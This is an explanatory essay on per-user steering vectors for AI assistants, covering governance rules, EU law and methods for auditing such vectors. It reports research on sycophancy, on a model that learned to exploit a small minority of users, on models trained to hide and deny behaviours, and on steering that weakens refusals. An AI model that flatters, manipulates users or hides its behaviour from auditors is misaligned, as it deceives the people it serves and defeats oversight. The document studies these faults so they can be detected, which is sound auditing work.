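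An assistant's unpersonalized version may not be completely neutral. ChatGPT's temporary chats leave out memories, custom instructions and plug-ins, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they also drop the user's chosen personality. In rare, high-risk situations, these chats can still use some context for safety. If a company used steering vectors to personalize its assistant, only the company would know whether turning off personalization also turned off the vectors.

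Even a clear difference between the two versions wouldn't show whether text or a vector had caused it. A user could look for a clue by asking the assistant to drop a habit, since the strong vectors in Kirk and colleagues' simulations were much harder to override than prompts. But training can make a habit just as hard to override, and a weak vector might be as easy to override as a prompt.

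## Arguments and rules about what users may not change

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a way to decide who should set the limits of personalization, before the large public chatbots offered it. They expected companies to run many branches of one model, each shaped by numbers that represent one user, much like a user vector. Kirk later led the trials of the warm vector.

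One framework has three tiers of decisions about whether each kind of behavior should vary between users and, if so, how far. For example, a user might be free to choose a sarcastic model but not a racist one.

| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One: fixed restrictions | Lawmakers, through rules that the company supplying the model must apply | No terrorist content, no threats of violence |
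| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The company that supplies the model, or one that builds an app on it | A house style, several viewpoints on contested questions |
| Three: personal preferences | The user | Tone, length, formality |

A rule in one tier overrides anything in the tiers below it. The model should mostly refuse requests that break Tier One, while it might respond to those that break Tier Two with a warning or an offer of support.

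The woman with the curt emails can ask for short drafts under Tier Three. Tier One doesn't stop the assistant from approving an email with the wrong deadline, so the company decides in Tier Two whether the assistant has to point out the mistake. Many hard cases are decided at that tier. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles should be used to sort rules into tiers. They also admit that anyone with enough skill and computing power could take an openly available model and offer it without these limits.

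### Stated and inferred preferences

In the 2023 framework, users decide their own preferences. Assistants now infer many of them, and company rules have started to treat inferred preferences differently from those users choose. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of rules in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec.

| Level | What can override one of OpenAI's rules at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing |
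| System | A system message from OpenAI, for example to vary a rule by age |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the company that built the app |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user or that company |
| Guideline | Any of these, or a hint such as context or the user's history |

Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing, because the rule against it is only a guideline.

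OpenAI also promised that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products would never override anything above the guideline level. It encourages but doesn't require other companies that use its models to do the same. Ten old emails are user history, so under this rule a vector built from them could change greetings and length but not honesty. In early 2025, thezvi found the rule against sycophancy at the user level. If it is still there, the woman may ask for flattery, but OpenAI may not infer that she wants it.

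This distinction is useful, but saved custom instructions are both personalization and an explicit request, and the promise doesn't specify which one they should be treated as.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the basic commitments, including the promise about personalization, hadn't changed. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. Users can therefore change more at the lowest level of the ranking, but the limits above it are much the same.

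### The case for wide control

OpenAI argues that if it trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a great many people. It also wants to avoid paternalism, so it prefers to put rules at the lowest level it can.

Kirk and colleagues add that an unpersonalized model isn't neutral, because its style reflects the tastes of the people whom companies paid to rate replies, typically fewer than a hundred. In one project, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another, about 20 people supplied 80 percent. These figures come from early projects, and companies may recruit more widely now, but any single default will suit some people better than others.

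This argument is weaker when a system shapes the preferences it follows. People can rate only the replies they see, so their early ratings influence which replies they see later. Using the system can also change what people want, as it did in the trial of the warm vector.

A defender of user control could answer that every default shapes people's tastes, and that explicit settings at least let people notice this influence and change their minds. This argument works well for a warmth slider but poorly for a vector that software keeps rebuilding in the background, because then the user never makes a choice she could reconsider.

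Letting one user personalize a model may also harm other people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of someone who tunes a model to write large numbers of misogynistic comments. They also fear that models fitted to each person's views would divide society, but they base this mostly on research on social media and describe much of their work as informed speculation.

### The case for a common floor

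Tier One and Tier Two form a floor that no user can go below, and OpenAI's root-level rules have the same purpose. Besides preventing harm to others, a floor protects people from omissions they can't see. The woman can tell whether a draft is too long, but she can't tell that the assistant has said nothing about the 14th. Shared standards of fact also matter when people have to decide something together, such as when they vote on a public policy.

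Critics can use OpenAI's own argument against this position, since a company that sets rules users may not change is also judging moral questions for everyone. Kirk and colleagues would let models express different political views, but only within liberal democratic values, which rules out fascism. Excluding fascism is still a political judgment that a company would be enforcing, though few of their readers will object to it.

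The best rules limit how an assistant influences people without limiting what they conclude. A rule against lying or exploiting insecurities protects a socialist and a conservative equally. Even a rule about honesty needs some interpretation. For example, OpenAI approves of an evasive answer when a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, because the user may be a parent with a child listening.

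People who agree that users should not be able to change some traits also disagree about which ones. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI's October 2026 version dropped its sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI called this retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz doesn't consider those traits style and wanted them ranked higher. The same disagreement would affect user vectors, because a company that classifies a trait as style has decided that software may change it without asking.

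### A floor set by the public

Someone can accept limits that apply to every user and still object to companies writing them. Kirk and colleagues complain that companies aligned their models with a narrow set of values that society had no chance to examine or influence. OpenAI has since taken a small step toward public involvement. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version of the Model Spec included changes based on public input, gathered through what it calls a Collective Alignment process.

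A company that runs a public consultation still chooses whom to ask and which suggestions to adopt. Public input also produces another average, which personalization was partly meant to avoid. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to exploit 2 users in 100 while its average rating went up. A majority who had never experienced this problem might see no need for a rule that protects the few it affects.

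Supporters can reply that the public should set only the minimum restrictions, and that democracies already combine majority votes with rights that protect minorities. This seems right for serious harms, but legislation is slow. Kirk and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the UK still hadn't passed its Online Safety Bill, long after social media had become widespread. The bill became law later that year.

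### From tone to dangerous requests

These positions differ less on particular cases than on principles. The table applies the distinction between stated and inferred preferences to six cases. It is one possible answer, not any company's policy.

| Behavior | If the user asks for it | If software infers it |
|---|---|---|
| Short drafts without greetings | Yes | Yes |
| A warmer tone | Yes, without encouraging dependence | A little, up to a fixed limit |
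| Arguments for one political side | Yes | No |
| Bluntness about health | Yes, with the same facts and warnings | In wording only |
| Agreement with a false belief | Only in fiction or role play | No |
| Instructions for a bomb | No | No |

Kirk and colleagues would give users complete freedom over format and tone, so the remaining concern is technical. In laboratory tests, even a steering vector for conciseness weakened refusals.

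Warmth is a harder case. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. The trial gives this rule some support, because the warm vector increased attachment without improving emotional health. The same vector also made the model more sycophantic on standard tests, so a user who chose warmth could get sycophancy without asking for it. Someone who favors wide user control might still say that a lonely adult is entitled to a companion he relies on emotionally.

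A user who requests a one-sided political speech knows it is one-sided. But if software infers her politics from old emails and slants its explanations to match, she has no reason to suspect that an argument is missing. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues suggested requiring several viewpoints on contested questions, which would prevent this slanting while still letting users request one-sided speeches.

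Someone with signs of a heart attack should be told to call an ambulance immediately, whether the wording is gentle or blunt. OpenAI's basic commitments include easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to safety. The same standard of accuracy can still lead to different advice for different people. For example, someone with kidney disease should get a different answer about painkillers than someone with healthy kidneys, and a model that knows the person's medical history can give it.

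A user's false belief can be a simple mistake, like the woman's wrong deadline, or a symptom of psychosis. Under OpenAI's October 2025 guidance on delusions and mania, the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing the belief. The same approach works for the deadline, since the assistant can acknowledge that the woman is angry and still give her the right date.

Under all of the positions, the model would refuse to help with the bomb. They leave open which other requests are dangerous enough to refuse, and under the three tiers the answer also depends on the country. A floor can vary by age too. OpenAI has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which add to the safety rules for everyone. A rule such as "stricter for minors" still holds for every user, because users can't change it to suit their preferences.

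### When the user can't read the setting

The woman can't read a user vector as she could a written instruction, and it isn't obvious how much this matters. People already use models whose weights nobody can read. Readable memory can also be incomplete, as OpenAI warns about its own summaries. One could conclude that only the assistant's behavior matters.

Somebody is likely to notice a fault in shared weights, as happened with the GPT-4o update, but a fault in a user vector affects only one person. That person could delete the note "prefers not to be contradicted" if the provider had saved it as text, but she can't object to the same tendency when it is stored as a list of 4,096 numbers.

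An instruction also records what a user has decided, whereas a user vector records a guess about what she wants. OpenAI's October 2026 guidance, which Mowshowitz quotes, discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this possibility and help her think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has made. A user vector comes close to breaking this rule, because it acts on a prediction of what she would like. This hardly matters for greetings, but it is serious if the prediction is that she would prefer not to hear about the contract.

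The same version has several pages on using context. As Mowshowitz summarizes them, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. It should use the information silently or mention it naturally where it can. Using it silently makes replies smoother but also hides its influence from the user.

Consent to "personalization" probably doesn't cover all of this. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) accept that personalization depends on inferring what people want, but they see a privacy problem when a system infers sensitive facts beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect, especially if it keeps them or uses them elsewhere. The same test is useful for behavior. An email assistant needs to learn that the woman skips greetings, and she would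 expect it to, but it doesn't need to learn that she dislikes contradiction, which she probably wouldn't expect.

But one subtraction can pick up both traits, and the provider may not know that the second is there. It can't properly ask for consent to a trait it can't describe. Showing her several replies with and without the vector before she agrees would be better than offering a switch marked "personalization", but a few samples may not include a reply in which the assistant fails to object.

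Even a correct inference about a user can be unfair to her. Kirk and colleagues describe a system that turned people's remarks into numerical profiles of their values, and it interpreted "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence. A user can easily dismiss a silly conclusion like this if it is written out in words, but not if it is one component of a vector.

### Company rules on flattery and manipulation

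OpenAI's position on flattery has been fairly steady. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the early 2025 aim that models should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. The October 2025 version adds that a model may push back when a request goes against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. So the assistant should tell the woman about the 14th and, if she insists, still help her with the email.

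OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. A root-level rule also bars the model from pursuing revenue for the company, so it shouldn't push the paid plan on a free user who mentions that money is tight. The rule would also cover a user vector that encoded when someone is most likely to buy.

OpenAI says it will never use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise doesn't cover a vector that tilts replies as a side effect, because a vector isn't a system message and the tilt is unintentional. The separate promise about personalization isn't limited to system messages or intentional effects, so it would be the better one to cite against a biased vector.

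Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Users have some of the same freedom over style under the constitution. They can ask for swearing or harsh feedback, and can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles if there is no sign of risk. Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection, and it may not tell even white lies. A user could ask for flattery under OpenAI's early 2025 ranking, so Anthropic seems to have set the stricter minimum standard for honesty.

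The constitution suggests recognizing manipulation by asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This test works well for deliberate tactics but less well for a steering vector, because outside software adds the vector and the model may be unable to report its effect. The provider would have to ask whether it would itself be comfortable disclosing how it is using the vector to influence the user.

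Both documents describe how models should behave, but models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. On the day it published the new version, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to Free, Go and signed-out users but not to the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro, so enforcement of the same rule can differ by subscription.

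### The EU ban on manipulation

Companies can change their own rules at any time, but the EU's AI Act is law. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if a practice meets every condition in the table. The right-hand column checks each condition against the manipulative reply about the supplier: "People already think you're a pushover. Send it now."

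| Condition | The reply to the woman |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguably met, since the reply exploits an insecurity |
| The aim or effect is to distort behavior materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Plausible, since pressure replaces the fact about the deadline |
| The person makes a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made | Met if she would have checked the contract |
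| The practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful for one embarrassing email |

The conditions are settled law, but how they apply to user vectors is still open to argument. The role of intent is unclear because the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative, yet an effect on behavior is enough even if nobody aimed for it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, cover manipulation that a system learned by itself, even if the company didn't intend it. On that reading, a provider couldn't defend itself just by showing that a vector had drifted.

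It is also unclear whether a steering vector counts as a subliminal technique. The user can't perceive the vector, but it acts on the model, and she reads the resulting text consciously. A regulator would probably do better to argue that the replies are manipulative.

The harm condition excludes most flattery. But the Act's introductory text includes harm that builds up over time, which could matter for a vector that shifts replies slightly in every conversation. The condition would be much easier to meet if a series of replies led someone to put all their savings into a bad investment.

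A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. The woman's fear of looking weak at work doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The law therefore leaves a lot of what people ordinarily call manipulation to the companies' own rules.

### User vectors as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to be readable or contain a name. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them.

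A vector stored under the woman's account seems to meet all three tests. It comes from her emails, the provider keeps it to adapt replies to her, and it changes what she reads. The conclusion that it's personal data is a strong inference from settled law. The inference would be weaker for a vector that the provider had separated from every account and could no longer trace to anyone.

If the vector is personal data, the user has a right to a copy. In 2023, the court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. A file of 4,096 numbers is faithful but not intelligible to her. It is unsettled whether the provider would also have to explain what the numbers do, and in how much detail.

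Some vectors may fall under stricter rules. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health and political opinions, and the court held in 2022 that this protection covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. Salha-Galvan and Xu warn that a personalized system may infer and use someone's political views without the person having disclosed them or agreed to this. If the woman's emails often mention her illness, the vector might contain some information about it. It isn't clear how easily anyone could recover that information, or how easy recovery would have to be for the stricter rules to apply.

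Consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed, and a general "personalization" switch may not meet that standard. But a company can sometimes rely on a contract with the user or on its own legitimate interests instead of consent, so a weak consent screen doesn't automatically make a steering vector illegal.

The right to erasure, which applies under certain conditions, is easier to honor for user vectors than for much else in a language model, because each vector is a separate file that the provider can delete without changing the weights. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues couldn't see how users would enforce this right against a large, opaque model.

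Removing only part of the data takes more work. Suppose the woman deletes one of her ten emails. If the vector v is a simple average, the provider can remove the contribution dᵢ of that email exactly:

v_new = (nv − dᵢ) / (n − 1)

If one of the numbers in the vector was 0.30 and the deleted email's value for it was 1.20, the new value is (10 × 0.30 − 1.20) / 9 = 0.20. The provider has to calculate this before it deletes the email, unless it has stored each dᵢ. This shortcut doesn't work for a vector from a classifier or gradient descent, so the provider would have to rebuild that vector from the other nine emails.

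The woman's legal right to this recalculation is less certain than her right to have the email deleted. If the updated vector still reflects the deleted message, she has a good argument that the provider hasn't finished deleting her data. That argument is weaker if the provider has already mixed her data into a direction shared by millions of users, where one email's contribution may be too small to trace to her.

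## How a provider could audit user vectors

An audit of user vectors is a planned check of whether personalized behavior stays within the global norms. It starts with records, because a provider can remove a deleted email from a user vector only if it knows which emails went into the vector. No provider seems to have published such an audit. The methods below come from research on shared vectors and on whole models, so a provider would have to adapt them.

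### Records for each vector

| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Which of the user's texts and which neutral texts went in | Trace an unwanted trait to its source, or remove a deleted text |
| The method, and the model that wrote the neutral texts | Spot a fault that many users share |
| The version of the language model | Find vectors that an update has made obsolete |
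| Layer and steering strength | Reproduce what the user received |
| Earlier versions, and the feedback behind each change | Measure drift, or go back to a good version |

Suppose the woman with the curt emails complains that her drafts no longer sound like her. The records may show that she wrote three of the ten emails for her boss.

The model version matters because a vector has its meaning only in the model whose activations produced it. After an update, the provider has to rebuild and retest every vector. In *SteerCheck*, a method for auditing steering vectors, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) also saved a hash of each vector before they looked at any test results. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does, so an auditor can use it to confirm that the tested vector is the one users received.

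Systems such as Fleet Pilot are harder to audit because they assemble a new vector for each request, so there is no single vector to inspect. If every request used five of a user's hundred stored directions, there would be more than 75 million possible sets, before counting the weights. The provider can't test them all, but it can log the directions and weights used for each reply so that an auditor can rebuild the exact vector.

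Testing the stored directions one at a time isn't enough, because their average can oppose refusal more directly than any of them does alone. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1) and two stored directions are (3, −1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate represents style. Each stored direction has a cosine similarity of only −0.32 to the refusal direction. Averaging them cancels the style coordinates and leaves (0, −1), which points directly against refusal. If the software then rescaled the average to the length of the original directions, the push against refusal would more than triple.

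### Checks on the vector itself

The check that requires the least computation is measuring the vector's cosine similarity to directions the provider already knows, such as those for refusal, agreement with false claims, and praise. Each comparison takes a few thousand multiplications, so a provider can run it every time any user's vector changes.

A user vector's cosine with a sycophancy direction is better compared with the spread among other users' vectors than with random directions. With 4,096 numbers per activation, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is six times what chance would typically produce. However, a model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, and vectors built from real text overlap more than random ones do. When Luo and colleagues drew directions at random from the eight main ones in their data, the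 cosines with their test vector had a standard deviation of 0.34.

A low cosine doesn't prove that a vector is safe. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B with a vector against sycophancy and measured how much more strongly the model preferred the less sycophantic of two answers. They also tried 320 random directions, nearly all of which had a cosine within a few hundredths of zero with that vector. On average, these produced 26.5 percent of the vector's effect. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73 percent, and some with a slightly negative cosine still shifted the model's preference the same way.

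The side effect in that experiment was welcome because it made the model less sycophantic. A provider can't count on the same result with another model or behavior, but it can start by testing the vectors with a high cosine.

### The same prompts with and without the vector

In the main part of the audit, the auditor runs the same prompts with and without the user vector, keeping everything else the same, including any stored memory. The vector is set to the strength the user gets. The auditor then scores both sets of replies for accuracy, agreement and refusals. The refusal prompts should include harmless requests that sound alarming, to catch false refusals.

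Each factual prompt in which the user is wrong needs a counterpart in which the user is right. Luo and colleagues turned 64 facts into such pairs and used them to test vectors meant to reduce sycophancy in two models, scoring each model in two ways. The vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models more likely to contradict users, whether or not the users were wrong.

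The table shows how this could look for the woman's emails about deadlines. The figures are made up.

| | Corrects her when she has the date wrong | Confirms the date when she has it right |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 90% | 95% |
| Harmless vector | 89% | 95% |
| Flattering vector | 70% | 98% |
| Contrarian vector | 97% | 75% |

An auditor who used only the first column would choose the contrarian vector as the most honest.

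Pairing the runs also reduces the number of replies needed. Suppose that out of 200 prompts, 25 replies go from correct to wrong when the vector is on, and 5 go from wrong to correct. The other 170 don't change and can be set aside. If the vector made no difference, the 30 changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance about once in 3,000 audits. An outsider comparing separate random replies needed about 360 of each kind to detect the same 10-percentage-point difference.

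Comparing scores with and without a vector isn't enough, because the model may break a rule even without one. So the provider should set two limits, one on how much a vector may worsen the score and one on the score itself.

Someone also has to grade the replies, and a provider with many users will want a language model to do it. Luo and colleagues had three people rate 1,368 replies and compared their ratings with those of a Gemma model. The model needed a macro-F1 of 0.80 but reached only 0.562, and it scored zero on at least one of the main categories. The people had agreed unanimously on whether each reply supported the true claim, so the task wasn't too vague to grade. Luo and colleagues based their firm conclusions only on the human ratings. Other models may do better, but a provider should compare its own model's ratings with people's before relying on it to grade thousands of replies.

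### Equal length and equal disturbance

If a vector changes the model's answers, the auditor also needs to know whether the direction is responsible or whether any push of that size would have done the same. This requires a fair way to compare pushes. Researchers often give all vectors the same length, but *SteerCheck* gives them the same KL budget instead. The budget is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behavior in question:

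κ = E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_cv(· | x))]

Here x is a neutral prompt, p gives the probabilities without steering, p_cv gives them with the vector v added at strength c, and E is the average over the prompts. For each direction, the software searches for a strength that puts κ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. For example, if a model is equally likely to choose either of two words and steering changes the odds to 71 to 29, the divergence at that token is about 0.10.

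Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For small pushes,

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information, is a table of numbers that describes this sensitivity. In an example with two numbers per activation, suppose the sensitivity is 0.20 along the first and 0.05 along the second, with no interaction between them. A vector of length one along the first has κ = 0.10 at a strength of 1. A vector of the same length along the second has κ = 0.025, and needs a strength of 2 to disturb the model as much.

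A provider that rescales all user vectors to one length and applies them at one strength may still change some users' assistants far more than others'. It could use a KL budget to set the strength for each user, or to flag vectors that cause unusually large changes. But a user vector is supposed to change ordinary writing, so some divergence is harmless. Average divergence can also be small even when responses to dangerous requests change a lot. The auditor should test vectors at matched KL budgets to find the cause of an effect, and at the strength actually applied for each user to find out what that user experiences.

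### Three kinds of comparison direction

With the budget fixed, Luo and colleagues compared their vector with 320 directions of each of three kinds.

| Comparison direction | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine with it of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | None |
| Random mix of the eight main directions in the activations | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| The original differences with random signs | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

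The last kind uses the same contrast pairs as the real vector but randomly swaps the two sides of each pair:

v = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

where each ε is +1 or −1. For the woman, some differences would point from the neutral email toward hers and others from hers toward the neutral one. This should destroy her style while keeping everything else about the method.

A quarter of the comparison directions still pointed largely the same way as the real vector, and all four that beat it had cosines with it above 0.80. The real vector narrowly failed this comparison under the strict threshold that the researchers had set in advance, but a direction that closely resembles the original is a poor test of whether the original is special. Adding more contrast pairs doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, which depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference. Luo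 and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cosines along with the result. For user vectors, other users' vectors would make a useful fourth comparison, since they would show whether an effect is personal or common to everyone.

Averages can hide failures here too. Steering raised the mean score by 4.23, but it lowered the score by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 test items.

Luo and colleagues also warn against treating a failed test as proof of no effect. They suggest planting directions of known strength to see what the test can detect. A provider could do the same by giving some test accounts a weak sycophancy vector and counting how many the audit detects. *SteerCheck* has been tried only on shared vectors, and its detailed cosine results cover one behavior at one layer of one model.

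### Testing a concept inside the model

Prompts can test only what their wording brings up. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) presents an audit that changes a concept inside the model instead. The auditor first describes how people will use the model, decides which concept its output must not depend on, and writes neutral test prompts. The auditor then builds a vector for that concept, steers the model from one end of the concept to the other, and measures how much the output changes.

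The software first removes whatever amount of the concept is already in the activation:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the concept vector, v̂ is v scaled to length one, ρ is how far the activation already leans toward the concept compared with neutral text, and λ ranges from −1 to 1. The sensitivity score S is the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs against λ. The model passes if |S| ≤ ε, a limit set in advance.

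In credit scoring tests, changing the applicant's stated gender altered Llama 3.1's predictions by less than 1 percentage point, but the internal test showed a sensitivity of about 5 points. In Saul-7B, a legal model, switching between two dialects of English changed conviction rates by about 2.5 points, while the internal test for race showed a sensitivity of about 20. When Cyberey and colleagues used prompts with strong indirect cues to gender, the results of the ordinary tests moved closer to those of the internal tests, which suggests that the internal tests had detected a real risk.

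A provider could adapt this test to check for manipulation, although the researchers didn't try that. The concept might be "worried about seeming weak at work", and the output might be the probability that the assistant approves the woman's email to the supplier. If that probability were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 at λ = −1, 0 and 1, the slope would be 0.10, and the assistant would fail a test that set the limit at 0.02. Repeating the test without her user vector would show whether the vector caused the failure.

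But the result depends on the choice of concept vector. When Cyberey and colleagues built race vectors from two datasets, the vectors' cosine similarity ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Most results were similar, but for Saul-7B the sensitivity fell from 19.7 to 4.6 points, probably partly because the two vectors came from different layers. An auditor should use at least two vectors for any important concept.

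### Searching for unknown faults

The tests so far look for problems that someone has anticipated. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the search for unanticipated ones. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and a tendency to deny it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each version and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behavior was right.

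| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many replies begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of long test conversations | 30.9% |
| A vector that steers the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a second model wrote a wide range of inputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easier half of the models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The honesty vector did harm because it often made the models produce false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them. Activations can still be useful to an auditor, but even a provider with full access to them would do well to spend much of its effort on varied prompts.

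Flattery was easy to find because it showed up in ordinary replies. Deference, meaning agreement with users who are wrong, was harder to find. The agent found it in 17 of 64 attempts using ordinary conversation and in 41 of 64 using summaries of long conversations. An audit for sycophancy should therefore include users who argue back over several turns.

One behavior resembled a fault in a single group's vectors. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who mentioned Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A provider auditing user vectors has an advantage because it can load any user's vector and check how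 the model behaves.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviors into the weights, so their success rates may not apply to vectors. More capable agents may also use the tools better.

### Asking the model whether it is being steered

An auditor might ask the model whether something has changed its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did this with seven models after injecting vectors for concepts such as "London". Without special training, the models reported an injection in at most 8 percent of cases, so a denial from such a model is almost no evidence that its activations are unchanged.

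Training greatly improved detection. The best trained model detected 95.5 percent of injections of new concepts, named the concept in 71 percent of cases, and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. But in the model where the researchers varied the strength, detection was near zero for weak injections. Detection also depended on how they had built the vector. Vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training were usually detected, but about 99 percent of vectors from principal component analysis were missed. A vector for a user's punctuation could easily be missed too.

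The training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1 percent to 23 percent, even without steering. Noticing a vector did not help a model resist it. In tests with vectors that pushed toward a wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B gave that answer 14 percent of the time before training and 40 percent after. A provider already knows when it is steering, so it has little reason to accept these effects.

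### How many users to test

Paired tests for every user after every change may cost too much, so a provider would probably test a sample. If a share q of users has a harmful vector and the test catches a harmful vector with probability s, the chance of finding at least one among n random users is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

Suppose that 2 percent of users are affected, the share in the experiment where a model learned to exploit a small minority. If the test never misses, the provider needs

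n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

so 149 users give a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the test misses half of the harmful vectors, qs is 0.01 and the provider needs 299. These numbers are almost the same for a million users as for a hundred million.

The second figure assumes that the misses are random. If the test can't detect a certain kind of flattery at all, a larger sample won't help, which is why planted faults are useful. Finding one affected user also leaves many others to find, since there would be about 20,000 among a million users.

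False alarms add work. In a sample of 299 users, about six would be affected, and the test would catch three of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other 293, about 15 of the 18 flagged vectors would be false alarms. A second test with new prompts would clear most of these, though it might also clear a harmful vector.

A provider can find problems faster by testing the users most likely to be affected. Suppose a provider has a million users, and 100,000 of them belong to a risk group that contains 80 percent of the harmful vectors. Testing random users from that group would find harmful vectors eight times as often, on average, as testing random users from the full million.

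| Sample from | Share affected | Users needed if the test never misses | If it misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2% | 149 | 299 |
| Risk group | 16% | 18 | 36 |
| Everyone else | 0.44% | 673 | 1,347 |

The risk group needs about an eighth as many tests. But a provider that tested only this group would miss the other 4,000 affected users, and it would gain nothing if it had chosen the group badly. A sensible plan is to test a random sample of all users and run extra tests on the risk group.

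Grouping users by vulnerability reduces their privacy. The people most exposed to manipulation may be lonely, ill or dependent on the assistant, and to group them the provider has to infer and store this information. The resulting list of vulnerable users could also be used to manipulate them. Choosing users by features of their vectors, such as a high cosine with a sycophancy direction, an unusual KL divergence or a sudden change, is less intrusive. These features are still personal data, but using them doesn't require a new profile of the person. If the provider tests the vectors on standard prompts, it also doesn't have to read anyone's conversations.

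### Monitoring over time

A vector that passes one audit can fail a later one if the software keeps updating it. The provider should repeat a fixed set of prompts and compare the results with the first approved version, not just the previous one. Suppose each weekly update raises the rate of unwarranted agreement by half a percentage point, and the alarm goes off at an increase of 2 points. Comparing each week with the one before would never trigger the alarm, although the total increase after 20 weeks would be 10 points. The provider should also rerun the prompts without any vector, because a change in the language model can look like drift in everybody's vectors.

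The results need to show the worst cases. If only 2 percent of users are affected, the average barely changes, and even the fifth-worst user in every hundred would look normal. The provider should also add new prompts to the fixed set from time to time, or developers may end up tuning the system to the test.

When a vector fails, the provider can switch it off immediately because the model works without it. The provider can then restore an earlier version or repair the vector, and test the result before turning it back on.

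### What users could check themselves

Users know things an auditor doesn't, such as whether an assistant has misjudged them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that showed people, as they chatted, how a Llama 2 model represented their age, gender, education and social class. It used simple classifiers to infer these traits from the model's activations. Users could also change a trait, and the software steered the model to match.

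Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns, it was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time. Over whole conversations, it was less accurate for women (59 percent) than for men (70 percent). Nearly half the participants found biased behavior. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the model shortened the plan to eight days when he set his social class to "low". Three users got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

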